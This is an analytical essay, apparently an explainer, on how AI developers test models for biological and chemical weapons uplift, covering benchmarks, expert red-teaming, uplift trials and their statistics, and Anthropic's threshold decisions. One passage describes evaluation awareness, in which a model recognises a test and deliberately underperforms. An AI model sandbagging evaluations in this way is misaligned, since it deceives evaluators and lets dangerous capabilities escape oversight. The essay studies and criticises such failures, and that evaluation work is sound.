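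Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic kept it under ordinary safeguards, saying that it "remains below our rule-in threshold". But a score below that threshold doesn't show that a model is safely below the danger level, as Anthropic has promised to do. The decision may well have been right, but these two tasks didn't support it. Anthropic had better evidence from outside experts, who found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly behind Opus 4.

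Agentic tests give the model software tools and let it work through a task on its own. SecureBio's include writing code for a laboratory robot, designing proteins and rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. On the rebuilding task, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Unlike question-and-answer tests, agentic tests can show whether a model notices its own errors and recovers from them. They also show whether it could take over computer work that a novice couldn't do. They mostly don't cover the physical work, though Cai reports that SecureBio has tried some model-written protocols in a real laboratory.

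Evaluators also have experts question the model freely. Staff with biosecurity experience from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning Opus 4 for Anthropic. They found that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. In one conversation, they gave it a research aim and a set of samples, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. SecureBio thought the model was probably less helpful to novices because it tended to withhold practical detail, but that it might be useful to experienced people.

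No fixed set of questions would have revealed the match with the unpublished study. Experts can follow up on a vague answer, try a different approach, and tell a fluent mistake from a good idea. But they stand in for a novice who couldn't do any of this. A few experts' impressions are also hard to compare from one model to the next. Gupta and colleagues accept such sessions as evidence that a dangerous ability exists, but not as a measure of how much a model would help non-experts in general.

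### Did the tests justify ASL-3?

The tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had matched or beaten experts on at least 27. It beat them on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic distrusted the human grading. Anthropic also used four public sets of questions about laboratory biology, with a threshold that required the model to reach the human level on all four. It reached or exceeded that level on three but fell well short on the fourth, which tested reading figures.

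Epoch AI examined this evidence along with the tests that seven other developers had published, or failed to publish. It thought the VCT was much more informative than the other common question sets. One of those asks models to find errors that the test's designers planted in published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Developers described most of the remaining tests in too little detail for outsiders to tell what they measured. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability may itself be dangerous. But companies also left out harmless details, such as how hard they had tried to get good performance from the model. Epoch worried that companies have an incentive to test badly or report too little, since finding a danger brings extra work and delay.

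In Epoch's comparison, Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic was the only company to state what result on each test would concern it. Epoch found no published biological results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The analysis also considered two objections from people who doubt that language models add much to the danger. They argue that an attacker still needs physical skill and a well-equipped laboratory. The companies' tests barely addressed either point. Epoch was unsure how strong the objections were, because the virologists it cites did not put physical skill ahead of other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. It thought that settling the matter would probably require experiments with people doing physical work.

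Epoch concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. Both conclusions can hold because the tests were also too weak to rule out the danger, and Anthropic's rule requires precautions unless a model is shown to be safe. Someone who would rather wait for proof of danger could accept Epoch's findings about the tests and still conclude that ASL-3 was premature.

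### How a low score can mislead

A model can fail a test that it has the ability to pass. So far I have treated a failed test as reassuring, because the logic of a rule-out test requires it.

The most ordinary reason a test understates a model's ability is weak elicitation, which means failing to get the model to do its best, for example by not giving it good instructions, suitable tools or enough time to reason. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology in its agentic tests but sometimes lost marks through trivial slips, such as wrongly indented computer code. A better set-up might have prevented these. The number of attempts matters too. On one set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% if Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which answer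 was right. That is reasonable for those questions, but it would be wrong for a task where the user can easily check the result.

Evaluators also have less time than attackers. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for one week, while an attacker could have months and could use tricks that other users had discovered since the release. A failure after a week of testing is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and evaluators have to leave a margin for what others will later get the model to do.

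Refusals can also look like inability. If a model declines to answer and the evaluator marks the answer wrong, the score falls even though the knowledge is still there. Evaluators therefore ask for a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" and SecureBio calls "railfree". This version isn't always as capable as the public one. On one of its long virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final Claude models did better than the helpful-only versions it had tested. The safest course is probably to test both and take the higher score, with a correction for refusals. The correction takes judgement, because models sometimes say they refuse and then give part of the answer anyway.

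A more troubling possibility is that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In a biology test, an aware model might be more cautious than with a real user, or might deliberately underperform. Multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology are fairly easy to recognise as a test.

More tests help less with evaluation awareness than with the other problems. If one team does a poor job of eliciting a model's abilities, another team may do better, and the gap between their scores will reveal the problem. But a model that underperforms whenever it suspects a test could lower all the scores, leaving no such gap. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use and check whether the results change, but they can never be certain that the model didn't recognize the test.

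All three problems make a model look less capable than it is, so a company that relies on low scores to rule out danger could release a dangerous model under ordinary safeguards. Scores can also be too high, because a model may have seen the questions in training, but that error would lead to needless caution.

### A proposed cut-off

Even with a perfect measurement, somebody would have to decide how much help is too much. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, proposed a threshold exceedance framework for deciding this before testing starts. It isn't strictly a test of the model alone, because it measures what people can do with a model, but it is meant to supply the cut-off that those tests lack.

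Non-experts with a little relevant education write a plan for an attack in an invented scenario, some with the model and some with only an ordinary search engine. Experts who don't know which plans had the model's help then grade each stage for accuracy, completeness and the chance of success. The framework counts as uplift both the improvement when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and the improvement when they use it to revise a plan they have already written.

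For the model to exceed the main threshold, some measure has to improve in both situations. Each improvement must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons. It must also be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is ten percentage points for an estimated chance of success, so that a tiny but reliable improvement doesn't count as a danger. Further criteria cover the quality of the model's instruction and whether the plans would be more likely to succeed than past attacks were.

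The researchers tried this with 527 participants and an unreleased model. They found material uplift for radiological weapons but none for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon added safeguards in response to the radiological result, and the result of a repeat test no longer exceeded the threshold.

The experts also judged that 19% of the biological plans contained instruction from the model at or above the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, well above the framework's 10% threshold for that criterion. Yet the people who received this help did not write materially better biological plans. The model gave expert-level answers in all four fields, but there was uplift in only one. This is fairly direct evidence that testing the model's answers cannot replace testing what people do with them.

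Nobody carried out the plans, so the framework's estimates of their chances of success are experts' guesses. The researchers chose several of the cut-offs after discussion with specialists, and they expect to recalibrate them as models improve. A different panel might have picked 5% or 20%. Recruiting hundreds of participants and dozens of expert graders is too expensive to repeat for every release.

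A more basic difficulty is that the framework treats a model as giving no material uplift unless the data show otherwise. Suppose a model appears to add six percentage points to the chance of success, with a plausible range from two points below zero to fourteen above it. The framework would record no material uplift, even though the true effect could be well over the ten-point line. Small groups make such a result more likely, and in the biological part of the study about 50 people used the model from the start. To rule out material uplift, a developer would have to show that the whole plausible range lies below ten points. The framework does not require this, so a company like Anthropic could still be obliged to apply ASL-3 after a finding of no biological uplift.

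## What trials with people can and cannot show

Gupta and colleagues tried out their framework in an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who have only other resources. Researchers have published only a few such trials with novices, and the results seem to conflict. In one set of trials, novices with a model wrote much better attack plans than those without one, and in another they answered about three times as many hard questions correctly. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with a model were no more likely to finish the work than those without one.

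### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets a model and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet. If people could choose their group, those who chose the model might also be more motivated or better with computers, and either trait could explain a better result. Random assignment tends to spread such traits evenly, at least when the groups are large.

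The control group supplies the baseline, so its members have to use the internet without AI. Researchers therefore have to block or avoid the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. If members of the control group use a model, the two groups become more alike and the trial understates the uplift.

The researchers also have to choose an outcome, the result by which they will judge the trial. They should register it publicly in advance, because a team that measures twenty things will probably find one that supports what it already believed. Graders shouldn't know which group a participant was in, but participants do know, and those with a powerful model may work more confidently because of it.

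Volunteers can't make a real weapon, so every trial leaves something out. In a planning trial, like the one by Gupta and colleagues, people only write down how they would carry out an attack. The plan can cover stages that nobody could safely rehearse, such as obtaining dangerous materials, but experts have to guess whether it would work. In a laboratory trial, people carry out laboratory work with harmless materials. Researchers can see who succeeds, but only at a few steps of the process.

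### Plans on paper

Anthropic has run several trials in which participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. People with a Claude 4 model, especially those with Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors.

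The drop in critical errors probably matters more than the higher scores, because a plan with nine excellent steps and one impossible step is still useless. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) count Anthropic's result among the reasons Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. But they also criticize earlier uplift studies for being extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants, for example. In a group of ten, one gifted person who scores 90% instead of 40% raises the average by five percentage points.

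The results of planning trials differ. Anthropic notes that a similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without language models, and attributes the change to better models. That is plausible, but Gupta and colleagues, who published a year after the release of Opus 4, found no material uplift in biological plans. The two teams used different models, participants and grading schemes, any of which could explain the difference.

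A planning trial may also overstate how much the model helps. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who used models wrote longer answers with many more step-by-step lists, and a grader could easily mistake length and lists for better content. Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies for a real attack.

The seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI could only forecast how much it would help a novice, since they didn't need the help themselves. The largest laboratory trial later showed that such forecasts can be badly wrong.

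### In the laboratory

Anthropic's first laboratory trial, in 2024, had only eight participants. They all tried fairly basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well at every task, including the people without a model. That left little room for a model to make a difference, so this pilot would have missed uplift even from a very good one.

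Anthropic wanted a larger study and co-sponsored one through the Frontier Model Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) appears to report that study. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before they were randomly assigned to work with or without them. The 77 people in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the ordinary internet, including instructional videos.

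The trial had five tasks, which together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so the results were never combined into anything dangerous. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used a model.

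Before the trial, the researchers registered completing all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and how much the models would help. This is a reason to treat the opinions of OpenAI's seven specialists with some caution too.

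The table gives the model group's success rate divided by the control group's, so a ratio above 1 means people with models did better.

| Task | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
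| Measuring genetic material | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The model group did better at four of the five tasks, though every uncertainty interval includes 1, the value for no difference. The best evidence of uplift comes from the task of keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes, and excluding people who dropped out loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

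People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. The lead could still matter, because a real attacker who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

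The participants' conversations with the models suggest why more participants didn't finish. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for keeping cells alive, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models therefore placed their first orders sooner, but were no quicker to order the right items.

### Why the trial leaves room for a doubling

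Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so luck has a large effect on the result. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. The model group's lower success rate, 5.2% against 6.6%, therefore doesn't prove that the models didn't help or that they got in the way.

A confidence interval shows how large. It is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and if researchers ran many such trials, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. The observed ratio is 5.2 divided by 6.6, or about 0.79. Statisticians work out the uncertainty of a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error here is roughly

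√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The terms 1/4 and 1/5, which come from the numbers of successes, account for nearly all of the uncertainty. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models that cut a novice's chances by three-quarters and with models that more than double them.

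Suppose the true success rates were 5% without a model and 10% with one. The researchers should then have expected about four successes in the control group and eight in the model group. Getting five and four instead would be unlucky, but not extraordinarily so.

Hong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.759 from a one-sided test for improvement. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The p-value is not the probability that the models made no difference.

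The trial was too small because its designers expected far more people to finish. They assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. Given the actual success rates, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

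7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this comes to about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as took part. A test that looks only for improvement, like the one that Hong and colleagues used, would still need about 250.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that it is above 1. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less weight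 than the outcome the researchers had registered, because they chose this analysis after the results were in.

For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the per-task estimate of 1.42 across three tasks would wrongly imply that the chance of completing all three nearly tripled. That calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the help is equal on each, but someone who is good at one laboratory task tends to be good at the next, and the help varied from task to task.

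### What it would take to show that uplift is small

Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial. Like the framework of Gupta and colleagues, it starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference, and drops that assumption only if the data are strong enough. Data from a small or noisy trial usually aren't. A company with a rule like Anthropic's needs the opposite starting assumption, that the model could give serious help until the data rule it out.

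An equivalence test reverses the assumption. The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest uplift they would consider too large, and assume that the true uplift is at least that large unless the data rule it out. A full equivalence test also checks for a large effect in the other direction, but here only the upper end of the confidence interval matters. The researchers have shown that the uplift is below the margin only if the whole interval lies below it.

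The core result would pass with a threefold margin and fail with a twofold one, because its interval ends at 2.62. But nobody set either margin beforehand, and a margin chosen after the results are in is worth very little, because the researchers can pick one that gives the answer they want.

Ruling out a doubling would take a much larger trial. If models made no difference and 6.6% of people finished either way, a trial would need about 460 people per group for a good chance of showing that the ratio of the two groups' success rates is below 2. Showing that the ratio is below 1.5 would take about 1,350 per group. A trial of an easier task needs far fewer people. If 55% succeed without help, as they did at keeping cells alive, about 80 per group would be enough to rule out a ratio of 1.5. But success at an easy task is much weaker evidence about whether someone could make a weapon.

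The conclusion also depends on whether improvement is measured as a ratio or a difference. In percentage points, the interval for the core tasks runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The trial therefore rules out an improvement of ten points, the cut-off that Gupta and colleagues used for plans. But it doesn't rule out a doubling, because doubling a success rate of 6.6% would add only 6.6 points, which is within the interval. One company could set its margin at ten points and pass its model, while another could set it at a factor of two and find the same data inconclusive. The ratio seems the better guide when success is rare, since twice as many successful attackers means roughly twice as many attacks.

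### When the work stays on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, of Scale AI, SecureBio and other organizations, found much clearer uplift in tasks that novices could do at a desk. Ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Participants with access to AI could consult several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

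Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is between three and four times the original. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. The expert virologists had scored about 22%.

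Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people with a model scored 53.4% and people without one scored 58.2%. The researchers gave everyone a key scientific paper, so the control group already had much of what a model might have provided. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a set of questions about general laboratory biology, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so on questions like these, novices' own judgement often lowered their scores.

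Novices with models beat the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended problems. They may be right, but a few participants had found the exam questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

An uplift trial measures what a particular group of people got out of a model. The gap between models alone and novices with models suggests that this may be far less than the model could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work, even though a picture can help a model identify what went wrong. If people learn to use models better, or companies make them easier to use, uplift could grow even if the models don't improve. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more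 were not significantly more successful at keeping cells alive, so telling novices to ask more questions may not help much.

### Can a model teach laboratory skill?

Sceptics can point to tacit knowledge to explain why good answers did not lead to finished work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot trial with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. If that is right, a model could provide everything in the textbooks and still be of limited use to a beginner who lacks manual skill.

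The trials support only part of this argument. Anthropic concluded from its 2024 pilot that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people had suggested, because even the participants without a model did well. The pilot is weak evidence, since it had only eight participants doing basic procedures, but the larger trial had a similar result for one task. More than half of its control group taught themselves to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because beginners normally learn from a mentor how to avoid contamination and judge the health of cells by eye.

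Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Anyone can watch the videos, so this learning doesn't add to a model's uplift. But it also means that a lack of tacit knowledge protects the public less than it would if beginners had nobody to learn from.

Assembling DNA stopped far more people, and much of the difficulty was a matter of explicit knowledge. Participants had to choose the right pieces and materials, and the models' suggestions were often wrong. A better model could correct those errors without improving anyone's manual skill. The low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that manual skill will remain a barrier, though it does show that completing several procedures in sequence is much harder than learning one.

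Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. Their trial can't show this because it took place entirely on computers, and they accept that the effect in a physical laboratory is still an open question.

### Newer models, better users and real attackers

All the laboratory evidence described here comes from models released by August 2025. Newer models have since scored much higher on the Virology Capabilities Test. Better models should make fewer of some mistakes that held back the laboratory novices, such as giving wrong sequences, but they may help less when someone contaminates their samples. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology tools have already reduced some of the models' errors, and warn against using their results to estimate the worst that advanced models could do.

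There seems to be no completed laboratory trial of similar size with a model from 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a small planning trial in which novices had five hours to work with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage. Comparing two models can show whether the new one adds to the danger, but not how much either helps compared with the internet alone.

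More skilled users might also get more from the same model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues did not find this pattern when they tested how well participants kept cells alive. But nearly all their participants were beginners, so the trial could show little about how a model helps someone with several years of training. A company whose threshold covers anyone with an undergraduate science degree should be careful about relying on a trial made up mostly of students who had not finished their degrees.

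The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The volunteers had a furnished laboratory and a list of available materials, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one process. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and join the tasks together, probably in secret. But the volunteers worked for at most 156 hours, could not study between sessions and could not ask another person for help. OpenAI's specialists thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist, which an eight-week trial with paid volunteers does not test well.

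If these differences affected both groups equally, the ratio between their results might still hold outside the trial, but they may not. Someone who works alone and in secret has fewer people to ask, so a model might help them more than it would help a student. It might also help them less, if the main obstacle is getting materials that advice cannot supply.

Even a very good trial is of limited use for a release decision because it takes so long. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Hong and colleagues began their trial in June, and they published the results the following February. If a company waited for such a trial before every release, its competitors would already have better models by the time it decided. More realistically, developers could run large trials occasionally and use cheaper tests to estimate how much more capable each new model is than the ones in the last trial. They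 would then need to know how test scores relate to laboratory success, and one trial with nine successes provides too little data to work that out.

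## The harder case of novel weapons

The novices in these trials were attempting work that trained people already know how to do. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, covers weapons that nobody has made before, and there is even less evidence for judging models against it. Researchers cannot recruit 600 people to stand in for a state weapons programme. Anthropic had to judge its most capable models against CB-2 in 2026 anyway, and each time it decided that they did not reach the threshold. By June it was much less sure of this, and it restricted the public's use of its new model in biology even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

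### What CB-2 covers

Under Anthropic's current definition, a model reaches CB-2 when it can "functionally substitute" for the human experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic harm. Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team that lacks one of the world's few leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish, including checking that it works.

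A model reaches the novice threshold, CB-1, if it significantly helps beginners with known weapons. CB-2 concerns a team that already has money and trained staff, and a model reaches it only if it can replace a person the team could not do without.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons used to be lower, covering models that could "significantly help" attackers, and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sets out the change to functional substitution. Anthropic was already using the new wording in June. In the August report, the company concludes that its models do not meet the new threshold. It also accepts that they may give the relevant attackers significant uplift, so some of them might well have met the old threshold.

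There is a decent case for the change. Almost any tool that is good at biology will significantly help a team of biologists, so the old wording might soon have applied to every capable model. Replacing a missing specialist is also more dangerous than helping a team that already has one. If ten hostile teams have the specialist they need and a 10% chance of success each, while ninety others have no specialist and no chance, one team will succeed on average. A model that doubled the ten teams' chances would raise that average to two, but a model that replaced the specialist for the other ninety would raise it to ten.

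The new wording leaves out help given to teams that already have a specialist. In this made-up example, the model that helped the ten teams would have doubled the danger without crossing CB-2, however much it sped them up.

CB-2 is also harder to test than CB-1. Questions with known answers can show whether a model knows what specialists know, but not whether it can come up with something new. Only a few specialists could recognise a good new idea. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on exercises in which experts work with a model for a day or two and other experts grade the result.

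### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5

The first of these judgements, on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, seems to have been fairly easy. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports the verdict as "not crossed", under the earlier wording. Another page of the summary, *Section 2*, reports that two specialists in chemical defence found the model a useful "force multiplier" but incapable of novel insights, and that the results in biology were similar. The verdict mattered less than usual because Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public, and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive work in cybersecurity.

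In June, Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic concluded that the model was near the CB-2 threshold but did not cross it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. That is hard to distinguish from significant help, which was the old threshold.

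The most striking evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

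Anthropic regards this as the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test, since it suggests that generalists with the model can match leading specialists. But six teams is a small sample. If the model had made all the teams equal, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. If a specialist team could still beat a generalist team two times in three, this would happen about one time in twelve, according to a simple statistical model of rankings. The result is therefore only about two and a half times as likely if the specialists had lost their lead as if they had kept a lead of that size. Because all the teams had the model, the exercise also could not show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

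Other tests gave mixed results. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, developed scenarios for a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, people with the model got significantly more help than those with only the internet, though the internet group had just three members.

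Anthropic considered two weaknesses disqualifying. Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended invention. It reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers thought was new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It would carry out a plan despite a flaw it had already identified, and it failed to account for how errors compound over a long programme.

It also gave broader reasons for doubt, which were that models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best out of one takes both scientific expertise and skill with language models. The need for skilled users is a weaker reason for doubt here than it is with novices, because a well-resourced team can hire people who know how to use a model, just as the crop exercise paired every biologist with such a person.

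Anthropic's list of limitations also includes, oddly, the company's inability to build the model's designs and find out whether they would work. Anthropic counted this alongside the disqualifying weaknesses, but it is a limitation of the testing, not of the model. An untested design may be better or worse than it looks. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, being unable to check would have been a reason for caution.

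### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Mythos 5.1 was a closer case. In its *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that it also fell short of CB-2.

Mythos 5.1 still had the two weaknesses of Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported two more. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what the cited papers found, and only someone who knew the field would notice. It also misjudged how much detail and precision a scientific plan needs. It gave estimates without hedging and drew up plans that ignored stated limits on laboratory space and staff.

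Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4. This supports Anthropic's verdict fairly directly, because CB-2 is about replacing a world-leading expert.

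Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems that the model had not pointed out. Together, the two exercises are better evidence than either alone that a model can close most of the gap between generalists and specialists, at least on paper and for this kind of problem.

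The experts had mostly tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, which modestly lowered its confidence, though it found similar ones in the version it released. Anthropic cleared the model because of its weaknesses, so a test version that exaggerates them makes the model look safer than it is. Such an error therefore matters more here than in an ordinary test.

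In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the system card on his blog, thezvi, agreed. The expert exercise now had two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's previous release, was 8.4 days.

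Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. These reports add less than they seem to, because if a task takes 15 working days, nobody can finish it unaided in 16 hours. A weapons programme may have years, so it matters more whether the participants could have done the work at all without the model.

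The best evidence for Anthropic's verdict is probably that no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2. For example, the model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Both findings fit the view that the model is very good at reading and calculating but still poor at judging what is worth trying.

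Even so, a score of 3 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a team with a world-leading specialist and no model would score 8, the model is far from replacing that specialist. If that team would also score 3, because nobody can write a feasible plan in 16 hours, the low score reflects the exercise more than the model. Some of the teams' difficulties came from the tools and products around the model, which a determined team could improve.

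### Why one missing ability is enough

For Mythos 5, Anthropic applied different burdens of proof to the two thresholds. It would put the model in CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, the default was to classify the model as below the threshold. Anthropic did so despite serious evidence that the model was close, because some necessary abilities seemed to be missing.

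Part of this asymmetry comes from the definition of CB-2. A team has to get from design to deployment, so showing that a model crosses the threshold means showing that it can help enough at every stage, while a gap at any one stage is enough to show that it does not. This logic is sound, because a team that cannot produce a workable design does not have a weapon, however well the model handles everything else.

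But the company has to be confident that the gap is real. Suppose CB-2 requires five abilities, and evaluators are 90% sure that a model has each of the first four but only 30% sure that it can invent something new. The chance that it has all five is then at most 30%, and about 20% if the abilities are independent. The model has probably not crossed the threshold, but a company that had promised to be 95% sure before clearing a model could not clear this one. Anthropic gives no percentage, but its phrase "much less clear" suggests that it is less than 95% sure.

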